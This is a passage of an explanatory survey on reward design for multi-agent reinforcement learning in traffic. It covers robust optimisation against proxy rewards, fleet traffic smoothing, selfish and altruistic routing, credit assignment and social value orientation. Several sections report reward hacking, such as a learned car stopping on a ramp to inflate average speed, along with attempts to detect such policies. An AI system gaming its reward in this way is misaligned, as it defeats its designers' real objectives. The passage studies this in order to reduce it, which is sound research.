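The penalty method still relies on one particular proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, April 2026) assumes that designers know only roughly how well their proxy matches what they want. Its max-min method covers every reward whose correlation with the proxy is r under the base policy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible on whichever of these rewards would score it lowest.

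Searching through all those rewards would be hopeless, but the worst one has an exact formula. With the proxy rescaled as before, the policy's score on it is

r × E_π[R̃] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E_π[R̃]²)

This bound is similar to the earlier one but tighter. In the example with r at 0.6 and √χ² at 1.1, the guaranteed gain in true reward is 0.23 instead of 0.20. The worst-case reward matches the proxy only as far as required and otherwise penalises whatever the new policy does more often than the base policy. If the new policy has learned to park on the ramp, that reward would penalise parking there.

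Liu and colleagues tested the max-min method on the same merge, with rewards on a different scale from Laidlaw and colleagues. The older penalty method had a true reward of −666, better than −750 for the max-min method and −1,004 for human-like driving. The max-min method did better in the worst case. With r set to 0.3, its worst-case score was −268, compared with −51,300 for the penalty method at the matching setting.

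A score of −268 is still very poor. Under some reward consistent with the proxy, the policy would score 268 standard deviations below human-like driving, so neither method comes close to guaranteeing improvement in this merge.

The max-min method is also sensitive to the choice of r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and the trained policy beat human-like driving only at 0.3 and 0.4. At the other seven it did worse, which counts as reward hacking under the threshold Laidlaw and colleagues use. The penalty method beat human-like driving at seven of the nine matching settings, although these covered only a narrow range of penalties. But 0.3 and 0.4 also had the best worst-case scores, which designers can calculate without the true reward. In this experiment, at least, designers could have used those scores to choose a good r, but they had no such way to choose the penalty.

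A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. This lets designers see which weights would hurt a policy most. The variant reached −675 on the true reward, but its worst-case performance declined when Liu and colleagues evaluated it on quantities that were missing from training. That weakness matters in the merge, where the missing quantity was commute time.

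### One hundred cars on a motorway

An average can also improve without anyone stopping on a ramp. On a busy road, one driver brakes a little too hard, the next brakes harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels back through the traffic. If a car absorbs the wave by slowing early and gently, the drivers behind it avoid the stopping and starting. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes an experiment on a circular track in which a single automated car damped the waves produced by 21 human drivers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley then built Flow, the simulator in which the ramp car stopped, and used it to train a controller that reproduced the result.

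The CIRCLES project tested this on a public road in November 2022. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of 100 cars of three makes on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. A central planner estimated the state of the traffic and sent each car a target speed. A controller in each car then combined that target with what the car could sense nearby, while people still steered. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the team tried several learned controllers and several based on explicit models of traffic over five morning rush hours, on a stretch of road with almost 300 cameras.

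*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how to train a learned controller for this road. In a one-lane simulation, the leading car replays a recorded drive from the interstate, followed by the automated car and then 24 simulated human drivers. The aim is for those 24 to use less energy than they would without the automated car. Training used four recordings full of waves, cut into 50-second pieces. In simulation, with one automated car in 25, fuel use fell by more than 15 per cent where there were many waves. With a similar controller, the automated car itself used 16 per cent less fuel, and the average for the whole platoon fell by 10 per cent.

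This objective also has a loophole, because cars use little energy when the one in front holds them at a crawl. A note by California's transport department (Caltrans), *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles(CAV) In California*, describes the need for controllers that balance obeying the planner with not falling too far behind in traffic. A car that drops back also leaves a gap that drivers from other lanes can move into on a real motorway, but the one-lane simulation doesn't include this.

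*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* reports that one of the 100 cars, using a model-based controller, dissipated a stop-and-go wave in open traffic, as measured by how much speeds varied along the cars' paths. This is good evidence that one car can smooth real traffic, but not evidence about learned controllers or total travel time. The whole fleet's effect is harder to establish because the team expected automated cars to make up only 1 to 3 per cent of the traffic, and nobody can replay the same rush hour without them. That month, Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) quoted one of the project's researchers, who expected that the cars "will not eliminate congestion" but would save fuel for everyone on the road.

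The learned controllers weren't trained with one another either. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) describes them as single-agent algorithms scaled up to the fleet. The test supports the idea that a reward for benefiting other people can produce useful driving, but it didn't test many drivers adapting to each other.

It also leaves open who might lose. The average includes the cars behind the automated one but may leave out cars in other lanes or queuing to join. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) propose that designers publish a document stating what a system optimises and what they assume about its effects, and update it once the system is in use. One of their examples is traffic control with Flow. For a motorway, such a document would be most useful if it stated whose delay the reward counts.

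### When more capable drivers exploit more

More capable learners exploited the reward more on the ramp, but this does not hold for every flawed reward. Pan and colleagues found some evidence for the link beyond network size. When a policy in the traffic simulator could choose its accelerations more finely, the proxy reward hardly changed but the true reward fell. However, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* covers nine flawed rewards across traffic, a pandemic simulation, a video game and insulin dosing, and only five led to a fall in the true reward. In traffic, penalising harsh acceleration too lightly did not lower the true reward. In the video game, the reward was for surviving with as little shooting as possible, and larger networks flew better, survived longer and also scored more points.

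More capability is harmful when the behaviour that scores highest on the proxy is bad for the true objective and weaker learners haven't found it. Capability helps when the highest-scoring behaviour is also good, as when longer training taught Gigaflow's drivers to merge. Designers can therefore learn a lot by asking what a perfect maximiser would do. At the ramp, they can answer this before training a network by comparing 28.6 with 25, but the question is much harder to answer for a whole city's road network.

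Stopping on a ramp takes no skill, unlike swerving round the end of a red line, so even a tiny network can do it. Size probably affected only whether the network learned in training that stopping raises the reward. If so, a small network is poor protection, because a longer or luckier training run might still lead it to learn this.

There is also little warning of such behaviour. When the penalty doubled, the true reward jumped from about −54,000 to about −1,000, which suggests two distinct ways of driving with little in between. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with a trusted policy's. For the merge with average speed as the reward, three detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one in 53, 55 and 71 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent for guessing. Measuring how long each car had been waiting would probably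 have worked better, but someone would first have to think of waiting as the problem.

In all these merge experiments, one learned policy controls a few cars and a formula controls the rest. The motorway drivers can't learn to leave or close a gap, and the car on the ramp has no reward of its own to weigh against the average. If every driver were learning from the average speed, each would have to work out how much its own actions changed a number that depends on everyone, which is the problem of credit assignment. Researchers could test whether blocking still emerges when every car learns by training all the cars at the merge, once on average speed and once on average travel time, and comparing how long cars wait on the ramp.

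## What limits purely private and purely shared rewards

A reward can measure exactly what its designers intended and still produce bad traffic. With private rewards, drivers that each maximise their own reward may all end up slower than if they had cooperated. A shared reward removes that conflict but makes it hard for a driver to detect what its own actions contributed. Under either kind of reward, drivers also have to learn while the others are learning, and they may settle on a poor pattern that no driver can improve by changing its own behaviour alone.

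### A short cut that fills up

Route choice is the simplest example of the problem with private rewards. Suppose 100 drivers travel to the same town every morning. The ring road always takes 20 minutes. The short cut takes n/5 minutes when n drivers use it, or 10 minutes with 50 drivers and 20 minutes with all 100. Each driver loses reward for every minute of its own trip. This reward has no loophole, since every driver is supposed to make its trip short.

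A driver on the ring road saves time by switching as long as fewer than 99 drivers are on the short cut. Self-interested drivers therefore keep switching until everyone's trip takes 20 minutes. If the drivers split evenly, half of them take 20 minutes and half take 10, an average of 15. This is the lowest possible average, because the total time with n drivers on the short cut, 20(100 − n) + n²/5, is lowest when n is 50.

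The even split doesn't last, because a ring-road driver that switches to the short cut reduces its own trip from 20 minutes to 10.2, a saving of 9.8. The 50 drivers already on the short cut each lose 0.2 minutes, or 10 minutes in total. The switch therefore adds 0.2 minutes to the total travel time, but the private reward counts only the 9.8 minutes saved. Transport researchers use the term "user equilibrium" for the outcome in which no driver can save time by switching, and "system optimum" for the one with the lowest total time.

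On a single morning, the even split leaves the ring-road drivers no better off than before. The full social dilemma appears when the same drivers commute every day and could take turns, which would give each of them an average of 15 minutes. A driver who ignored the rota and always took the short cut would average 10.1 minutes, but if everyone did that, they would all take 20 minutes again.

A private reward gives a driver no reason to consider others before joining a crowded road, because joining does not risk a crash the way refusing to yield at a merge does.

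### Automated commuters in a small town

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulates this kind of choice on the road network of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. Each day, 1,200 human drivers set off within the same hour, and each picks one of three routes. The drivers are simulated with a standard behavioural model, in which they mostly choose the route they expect to be fastest and revise their expectations after every trip.

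After 1,000 days, 377 of the human drivers switch to automated cars. Each automated car has its own small neural network and learns by deep Q-learning, a method that estimates how good each available action is and usually takes the best. Only the automated cars learn for 3,000 days, then the humans adapt too for the last 2,000.

The researchers tried six rewards, giving all the automated cars the same one each time. The table compares travel times at the end of the experiment with those just before the automated cars arrived, averaged over three runs. Negative numbers mean shorter trips.

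| Behaviour | Aim of each automated car | Automated cars | Humans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Shorten its own trip | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Collaborative | Shorten its own trip and the automated cars' average | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Social | Shorten its own trip and everyone's average | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Competitive | Shorten its own trip and lengthen the humans' | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
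| Altruistic | Shorten everyone's average | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious | Lengthen the humans' trips | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The selfish cars crowded onto the best routes, and some humans moved to a slower one. Traffic as a whole still became slightly faster, probably because the simulated humans choose routes imperfectly, which left some time savings available to the cars. But selfish learning harmed the humans, who had no part in the change. Trips got longer in some parts of the town and shorter in others.

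Surprisingly, the altruistic cars worsened the average travel time of the drivers around them, even though their reward was based on it. Since they did badly on the quantity being rewarded, they can't have been exploiting a loophole. The likely cause is a weakness of shared rewards, which the arithmetic below shows.

Selfish cars show the same pattern in larger networks. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt and automated 40 per cent of them. Selfish automated cars shortened their own trips by 3.7 per cent and lengthened the humans' by 1.7 per cent. The average trip across all vehicles became 0.5 per cent shorter.

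### Dilemmas made of many small actions

Choosing a route is a single decision. At a congested junction, selfishness consists of many small actions, such as creeping forward or closing a gap, and no single one of them counts as refusing to cooperate. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, dealt with this by applying the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. They pair up trained policies, let them play, and record the long-run returns:

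- R, for each player when both cooperate;
- P, for each player when both defect;
- T, for a defector whose partner cooperates;
- S, for a cooperator whose partner defects.

The game is a sequential social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear of being the only cooperator (P > S), or both. The commuters' rota involves greed, because a driver who breaks it alone saves nearly five minutes a day. It doesn't involve fear, because a driver who keeps it alone loses nothing, as both roads then take 20 minutes.

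Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents in two simple games. In Gathering, players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and much less when they were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey animal and earn more if both are close by at the capture. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers argue that extra capacity helps agents learn the harder behaviour in each game, since aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking up apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

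On this account, merging resembles Wolfpack, because pushing in takes little skill, whereas Gigaflow's drivers needed a hundred times as much experience to get everyone through the bottleneck as to stop crashing. Patience can also favour either cooperation or defection. Gigaflow's mild discounting made its drivers more willing to wait, but in both of these games, agents that discounted the future less defected more readily. In Gathering, at least, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later.

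These games have two players on a small grid, so they can suggest what to look for in traffic but not how often it occurs. Researchers still use such games as tests, and *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt a set of them to run faster on modern hardware.

### Taking the partner's learning into account

An ordinary learner chooses the action that earns it the most reward given how other agents behave now, without accounting for how that action will change what they learn. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that includes this effect, so that agents with purely private rewards can cooperate in some social dilemmas.

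The learning-aware agent plays a long series of games while its partner keeps updating its own policy between them. The agent's network has a memory that covers the whole series, which lets it detect how the partner is changing. Training also assigns credit differently. An ordinary method credits an action with the rewards that follow in the same game. The learning-aware method adds the rewards from later games. Since the partner learns from a batch of B games played in parallel, one action can influence its behaviour in all of them, so the credit for an action is

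(1/B) × (reward from the rest of this game + reward from later games across the whole batch).

Leaving out the other games in the batch makes the estimated effect on the partner far too small. In the experiments, agents trained with this underestimate ended up defecting.

The main test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner gets −1. Learning-aware agents extorted ordinary learners by rewarding cooperation just enough to keep them cooperating, while defecting part of the time. When two extortionists met and continued learning, both moved towards full cooperation because neither would give in. Groups that mixed ordinary and learning-aware agents also reached cooperation, but a group of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection.

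Meulemans and colleagues then tried a richer game, in which two players pick apples that grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with earlier methods and attacked each other less. When paired with ordinary learners, they did less than their share of the cleaning, but the ordinary learners still earned more than when paired with agents trained with the earlier methods.

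None of these tests involved driving. The method also needs the same parties to meet repeatedly and at least some of them to learn from the encounters, conditions that traffic often lacks. Two strangers at a junction meet once, with policies that are already fixed. Rival fleets that regularly retrain on each other's traffic would come closer to meeting these conditions, but the extortion result suggests that one fleet might benefit from pushing in until the other fleet's cars learn to give way.

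### One car's share of an average

A shared reward removes the motive to defect. If every commuter were rewarded for a shorter average trip, a driver would gain nothing by switching to the short cut when traffic is evenly split between the routes. But credit assignment is difficult, because each driver has to learn the effect of its own choice from a reward that depends on everyone's choices.

When a shared reward averages the results of 20 cars, a driver that improves its own result by 1 without affecting the others raises the average by 1/20, or 0.05. The other 19 cars' results also vary for reasons unrelated to what that driver did. If these variations are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, they give the average a standard deviation of √19/20, or about 0.22. This noise is more than four times as large as the effect the driver needs to detect.

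Averaging over many trials helps, but the number needed grows with the number of cars. For the effect to reach twice the remaining noise, the driver needs about 76 trials of that action with 20 cars and about 400 with 100. These figures are for one action in one situation, and they assume the driver already has an accurate forecast to compare the results with. If the other cars' results rise and fall together, as they do in a jam, the noise cancels less and the driver needs even more trials.

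The altruistic cars in Csömör faced a harder version of this problem. Their reward was based on the average travel time of drivers who set off within five minutes of them, typically about 200 drivers. If a car took a route that was two minutes slower and helped no one, that average changed by only about 0.6 seconds. Another 376 automated cars were trying out routes at the same time, so it isn't surprising that many altruistic cars never learned to avoid slow routes. The cars with the "social" reward did learn, but half of their reward was their own travel time, a much clearer signal, and they behaved almost exactly like the selfish cars.

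One remedy is to compare the shared result with what it would have been without the driver. Researchers call this a difference reward. In their Ingolstadt experiments, Psarou and colleagues ran each simulated day again with one automated car removed and everyone else's route unchanged. The extra time that the car imposes on all the others is its marginal cost, m, and its reward is

−(own travel time) − β × m,

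where β sets how heavily the marginal cost counts. When β is 1, this reward ranks routes by total travel time, because the run without the car is the same whichever route the car chose. But much of the noise cancels, since the other drivers make the same choices in both runs. For a commuter considering the short cut at the even split, the calculation is 10.2 minutes of its own plus 10 minutes imposed on others. That comes to 20.2, so the ring road wins.

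With β at 0.1, the slowdown for human drivers in Ingolstadt shrank from 1.7 to 1.1 per cent, and the overall saving rose from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. The automated cars did no worse than when they were selfish. Raising β to 0.2 improved the result for human drivers by another 0.1 percentage points, but worsened it for the automated cars by 1.3 points and made traffic as a whole slower than at 0.1. In principle, a weight closer to 1 should bring the cars nearer to the lowest total time, so the problem is probably in the learning. The marginal cost adds up changes in more than a thousand other trips, and in a detailed traffic simulation, removing one car can shift many of those trips by a few seconds, roughly at random.

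The extra runs also require a lot of computation. Calculating the marginal cost for about 414 cars over 10,000 training days took more than four million additional simulations. The researchers therefore tried giving the new reward only to the cars whose choices affected total traffic most. When they chose the top 10 per cent, those cars ended up 0.2 per cent slower than before automation, while the other automated cars became 4.2 per cent faster. This looks like cooperation, with a few cars travelling more slowly so that the rest could go faster. But the study doesn't report how the same few cars fared under the selfish reward, so they may have been on routes with little to gain.

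### Drivers that leave the work to others

Poor credit assignment can also produce drivers that contribute nothing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes a two-agent case in which one agent is active and the other does nothing useful.

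Suppose one driver learns early to cross a junction smoothly. When a second, clumsier driver experiments, it mostly gets in the first one's way and the shared reward falls. Training then reinforces staying out of the way, and the second driver never practises enough to become useful. Unlike the car that raised average speed by stopping on the ramp, this lazy driver could raise it by moving but hasn't learned how. A driver may also get credit for an improvement that came from a car it couldn't observe, and then repeat an action that had no effect.

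Sunehag and colleagues proposed value decomposition. Each agent's network estimates a value for each of its own actions, and training adjusts all the networks together so that the values add up to the team's return:

Q_total = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

After training, each agent picks the action it values most. If a lazy driver's waiting contributes nothing, repeated comparisons should give waiting a low value, even when the team does well. Sunehag and colleagues got better results with this method than with the alternatives they tried. A later method, QMIX, replaces the plain sum with a learned combination in which raising one agent's value can never lower the total.

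A sum works when the cars' contributions are roughly separate, but at a narrow gap they depend on each other. In the earlier example, the two cars' rewards total −20 if both go, 1.6 if only one goes and 0 if both yield. The following sum of two separate values fits these totals best if both cars act at random while learning.

| | True team reward | Best fit by a sum |
|---|---|---|
| Both go | −20 | −14.2 |
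| One goes | 1.6 | −4.2 |
| Both yield | 0 | 5.8 |

The sum cannot represent that going is good only when the other car yields. Crashes lower the value of going in general, so both cars learn to yield and neither gets through. The method would do better if the cars could observe a difference between them, such as which is nearer, because each network could then assign separate values to the two roles.

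### Combining private and shared rewards in COIN

An obvious option is to combine private rewards, whose signal is clear but may favour the wrong goal, with shared rewards, which reflect the right goal but give a fainter signal. *COIN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a training system of the same name that does this for steering and acceleration in the MetaDrive simulator. Each car earns reward for moving forward and for speed, gains 10 on arrival, and loses 5 if it crashes or leaves the road. It is trained to maximise the sum of its own return and the return from the average reward of all the cars present.

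Training uses two critics, which are networks that forecast return. One forecasts a car's own return from what that car observes, and the other, a central critic, forecasts the shared return from every car's state and action. The central critic has one module that learns how each pair of cars affect each other and another that estimates which cars matter most at a given moment. After training, the critics are no longer used, and the driver acts only on its own observations.

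The closest comparison is ITD3, which uses the same basic learning algorithm with only private rewards. The researchers trained each method eight times and ran 160 test episodes in total.

| | ITD3 (private) | COIN |
|---|---|---|
| Junction, 30 cars: reached goal | 72.7% | 88.8% |
| Junction: collided | 21.8% | 3.9% |
| Roundabout, 40 cars: reached goal | 81.1% | 90.7% |
| Roundabout: collided | 12.1% | 3.2% |
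| Bottleneck: reached goal | 87.9% | 96.3% |
| Bottleneck: collided | 6.6% | 1.6% |

COIN's successful cars took about 9 per cent longer than ITD3's at the junction, but they were quicker at the roundabout and the bottleneck, so they weren't avoiding crashes merely by driving slowly.

These improvements are large, but they are weak evidence that drivers became more willing to sacrifice their own reward for others. With 30 cars, each other car's reward enters a driver's objective with a weight of 1/30. Giving up 1 point of its own reward therefore raises a driver's objective only if the others gain more than 31 points in total. The shared term also barely changes the incentive to avoid a crash. A collision in which both cars lose 5 points lowers the driver's objective by 5 under private rewards and by about 5.3 under COIN. That small difference is unlikely to explain a fall in collisions from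 22 to 4 per cent.

The central critic's modules are a more plausible cause. With both modules removed, COIN's success rate fell to 67.6 per cent at the junction, below ITD3's 72.7, and to 80.1 at the roundabout, also slightly below ITD3's. Adding the average reward therefore did not help without a good way of working out who affects whom. It would be useful to test the same modules in a critic that forecasts only private return. If collisions fell just as far, the shared reward would have contributed little.

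The COIN paper also credits a counterfactual baseline, a forecast of the shared return that leaves out the driver's own action. The driver's update subtracts this baseline from the central critic's forecast. Because the baseline doesn't depend on the action the driver is choosing, subtracting it cannot change which action the update favours. Training the baseline could help indirectly by improving layers it shares with the critic, but the paper's ablations don't isolate the baseline's effect.

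Zhang and colleagues say that methods relying only on shared returns produce lazy agents. Their comparison includes no method trained only on the shared average, so their experiments do not test that claim on these roads.

### Learning while the partners change

Credit assignment is harder because the other drivers change. Rahmani and colleagues list both problems among the main difficulties for multi-agent learning in driving.

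Suppose both cars at the narrow gap have learned to yield, and go only 5 per cent of the time to explore. Under private rewards, going then earns 0.45 on average and yielding earns 0.03, so each car learns to go more often. If both make a large change after the same batch, they both start going and crash, and the next batch pushes both back towards yielding. Small updates like PPO's reduce these swings, but each car is still learning from data about a partner that has since changed.

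Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues isolated this problem in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), using a route-choice game in which the drivers' interests do not conflict. Twenty-two drivers choose between a short road that ends at a yield sign and a slightly longer road with priority. Traffic is fastest when everyone takes the short road, and no driver can then do better by switching. The researchers checked all 1,024 combinations of choices by the ten automated cars and found no other equilibrium. Simulated humans learned to take the short road within 200 days.

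When the ten automated cars learned together from private rewards, they did not reach this outcome within the training time. With three learning methods and repeatable traffic, their trips averaged 62 to 66 seconds, and the remaining humans' trips averaged 64 to 70. Adding the cars' marginal cost to the reward cut the averages to 57 to 59 seconds for the automated cars and 51 to 52 for the humans. The best outcome was the same under both rewards, so the change must have helped by making that outcome easier to learn.

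The yield sign suggests how, because in one sample of choices a single car on the priority road delayed a car on the short road by 21 seconds. While other cars are still experimenting with the priority road, the short road looks slow, even though it is best once they stop. The marginal cost includes the delay an experimenting car causes, which a private reward omits. The benefit was tiny on the real network of Saint-Arnoult in France, where ten automated cars trained for 300 days and total travel time fell by about 0.02 per cent.

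Independent learners can settle on a poor combination of actions even when the average signal is right. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) shows that this can happen when a batch contains, by chance, too many of some joint actions and too few of others. Two cars that each go half the time should, on average, both go in a quarter of their meetings, but in a batch of eight they might both go four times or never. The study uses a central sampler to select the combinations missing from the batch. With fixed policies, the sampler reached the same accuracy with 30 to 50 per cent fewer samples.

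### Safe habits that are hard to leave

Sometimes learning settles on a safe but mediocre habit. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a small example in which two agents each choose a position. They do best if both stand at position 2, but if one strays to 1 or 3, they incur a penalty of 10. Standing together at position 4 earns less, but a straying partner does less harm there. Ordinary learners mostly end up at 4. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. It happens because an agent judges an action by its average result with partners that haven't yet learned to match it.

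The same problem can arise on the road under either private or shared rewards. Suppose ten cars keep blocking a junction. If all ten wait until their exit is clear, each saves 60 seconds. If even one pushes in, the junction stays blocked and every car that waited loses 5 seconds. A driver that waits alone loses 5 seconds of private reward and lowers the shared average by half a second, so its experience discourages waiting under either reward.

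With private rewards, waiting earns a driver more reward than pushing in only if each of the other nine waits more than about 75 per cent of the time. A shared reward lowers that threshold to about 58 per cent because it includes everyone's savings. Untrained drivers that wait half the time are below both thresholds, so they learn to push in. They then rarely discover the benefit of all waiting, because if each driver waits on 10 per cent of occasions, all ten will wait together in only one of every ten billion attempts.

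*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this exponential decline as the reason teams stay close to their current behaviour. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that a network fits common combinations most closely, so it underestimates the rare good one even when it occurs.

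Optimistic methods counter this by giving more weight to an action's better outcomes. In the position game, that helps agents reach position 2. It is riskier in driving, because the outcomes an optimistic driver discounts include crashes. A safer option in simulation is to explore jointly. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions* keeps track of promising alternatives and has the whole team try them together. At the junction, designers could make all ten cars wait in some training episodes until the drivers usually choose to wait. Once each driver waits more than about three quarters of the time, its private reward is enough to sustain the habit.

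## How weighting others' rewards shifts drivers between competition and cooperation

Designers can also give others' rewards a negative weight, so that a driver gains when others lose. Comparing drivers trained with different weights helps show how much of their courtesy comes from the weight and how much they still have to learn.

### An angle between selfish and altruistic

Social psychologists express this weight as an angle, φ, called social value orientation. A driver with angle φ maximises

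utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × others' reward

| Angle | Weight on own reward | Weight on others' reward | What the driver pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90° | 0 | −1 | Others' losses, whatever happens to itself |
| −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | The largest lead over others |
| 0° | 1 | 0 | Its own reward |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | The total |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | Others' rewards, whatever happens to itself |

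Only the ratio of the two weights, tan φ, affects which action scores highest. The earlier mixed reward, with weight w on others' rewards, leads to the same choices when tan φ = w / (1 − w).

Suppose a car on a motorway can open a gap for a car on the ramp, with no risk of a crash either way. Opening the gap costs the motorway car 0.2 and gives the merging car 1. The motorway car gains utility by opening it if

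−0.2 × cos φ + 1 × sin φ > 0

This requires tan φ to exceed 0.2, or an angle above about 11 degrees. Opening the gap scores −0.11 at 5 degrees, so the car drives on, and 0.15 at 20 degrees, so it makes room. Below −11 degrees, the driver would accept a loss of 0.2 to close a gap that another car was about to use.

The threshold also depends on whether the designers add up or average the other drivers' rewards. If ten other cars are nearby and only the merging car benefits, the total of their rewards rises by 1 but the average rises by only 0.1. With the average, the driver doesn't open the gap until φ exceeds 63 degrees. A driver with the same angle can therefore cooperate in one system but not in another.

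### Helping a car whose reward is wrong

Suppose instead that the merging car's reward measures only its speed, and the gap leads it into a fast lane that takes it past its exit. Its reward still rises by 1, but it loses 0.5 on the true objective. A selfish motorway driver would keep the gap closed, while a driver at 20 degrees opens it, giving up 0.2 and leaving both cars worse off. A larger weight on others' rewards would make this mistake more likely.

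Altruism can also lead one driver to help another exploit a loophole. In the Tartu simulation, a car could gain about 0.2 in reward by going round the end of a red line instead of waiting. If keeping that lane clear reduced an oncoming car's reward by 0.03, the oncoming car would still keep it clear at any angle above about 9 degrees.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025), which generates traffic scenarios, criticises models that apply social value orientation to the whole of another driver's reward. A driver usually can't observe where another car is going, so it can realistically consider only the other's safety and comfort. Considering only these would avoid the mistake with the exit, but it would also remove most of the reason to open a gap when nobody is in danger, since the merging car mainly gains progress. A simulator can calculate the full reward during training, but the trained driver still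 has to guess what would help the other car from how it moves.

The paper also argues that a single angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, which gives little weight to anyone's safety, including its own. Designers need separate weights for safety and progress to represent that difference.

### Making room for a merging car

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) put four learning cars among 20 simulated human drivers on a motorway that another car had to join. Cars could not stop on the motorway or the ramp, so a car that failed to merge hit the barrier at the end of the ramp. The researchers set up the traffic so that no single learning car could make room for the merging car.

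Each learning car could change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The reward for its own driving depended on distance, speed and smoothness. The social part covered other vehicles and added a bonus for a successful merge, which the researchers describe as the dominant signal. A second angle set how much weight the car gave to automated versus human-driven cars. To keep training stable, the researchers updated one car's policy while holding the other three fixed, then copied the new policy to all four.

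When the learning cars were rewarded only for their own outcomes, most attempts by a human-driven car to merge failed. Most also failed when the rewards included outcomes for other learning cars but not for human drivers. The researchers then gave both groups equal weight in the reward and compared one altruistic car with four.

| | One altruistic car | Four altruistic cars |
|---|---|---|
| Failed merges | 74.4% | 12.2% |
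| Runs with a crash | 74.5% | 12.8% |
| Average distance travelled | 268.5 m | 334.4 m |

The researchers also trained cars at many angles from 0 to 90 degrees. Crashes and failed merges were least common at intermediate angles, so complete altruism was not the best setting even for helping another car.

Both the learning cars and the human-driven ones travelled further on average when the learning cars were altruistic than when they were selfish. This weakens the objection that a whole queue had to slow down for one car. It doesn't show that each altruistic car gained by helping, because all four learning cars switched from selfish to altruistic together. A single learning car might still do better by leaving the others to make room.

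In a separate comparison, Toghi and colleagues gave the merging car its own entry in each driver's observation, which reduced failed merges from 4.2 to 1.7 per cent. Most merges succeeded without this entry, so drivers either found the merging car among their other neighbours or had learned to make room at that point on the road whether or not a car was merging. Sending the trained cars past an empty ramp would distinguish these explanations.

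### Learning how much to care

Finding a good angle by hand is laborious, and the best one may differ from road to road. In the same year, Peng and colleagues introduced coordinated policy optimisation (CoPO), which learns the angle during training. They had first trained cars at a simple roundabout with random angles between 0 and 90 degrees and given each car its angle as an input, much as Gigaflow later did with its reward weights. When they tested the cars at one angle at a time, the success rate peaked at an intermediate value.

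CoPO repeats the following steps.

1. Each car entering the scene draws an angle from a bell-shaped distribution. The average angle starts at zero.
2. The cars drive, and the algorithm records each car's own reward and its neighbourhood reward, which is the average reward of the cars within 10 metres.
3. Separate networks forecast a car's own return, its neighbourhood's return and the return from the average reward of all the cars present. Comparing outcomes with these forecasts gives three advantages for each action.
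4. PPO updates the driving policy, using cos φ × own advantage + sin φ × neighbourhood advantage.
5. The algorithm adjusts the average angle and its spread in whatever direction would have made the policy update better for traffic as a whole.

For the last step, the researchers define a global objective, the total reward of all the cars over an episode. The algorithm calculates how a small change in φ would have altered the policy, and how that alteration would have affected the global objective. Increasing φ slightly changes the advantage used for driving by

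−sin φ × own advantage + cos φ × neighbourhood advantage

When the angle φ is zero, only the neighbourhood advantage remains in its update. The angle therefore rises if learning to help neighbours also tends to raise the global objective, and becomes negative if such learning tends to lower that objective. In the experiments, φ rose gradually in all five scenes.

The scenes, built in MetaDrive, were a roundabout, a junction without traffic lights, a row of toll gates, a bottleneck and a car park. Each car earned reward for progress towards its destination and another reward or penalty when its drive ended. The table shows the percentage of cars that reached their destinations, averaged over eight training runs.

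| Scene and starting number of cars | Private reward | Angles fixed around zero | Neighbourhood reward only | CoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, 40 | 70.8 | 62.4 | 65.7 | 73.7 |
| Junction, 30 | 60.5 | 70.2 | 66.8 | 79.0 |
| Toll gates, 40 | 82.9 | 60.5 | 57.3 | 86.1 |
| Bottleneck, 20 | 72.4 | 71.3 | 71.6 | 79.7 |
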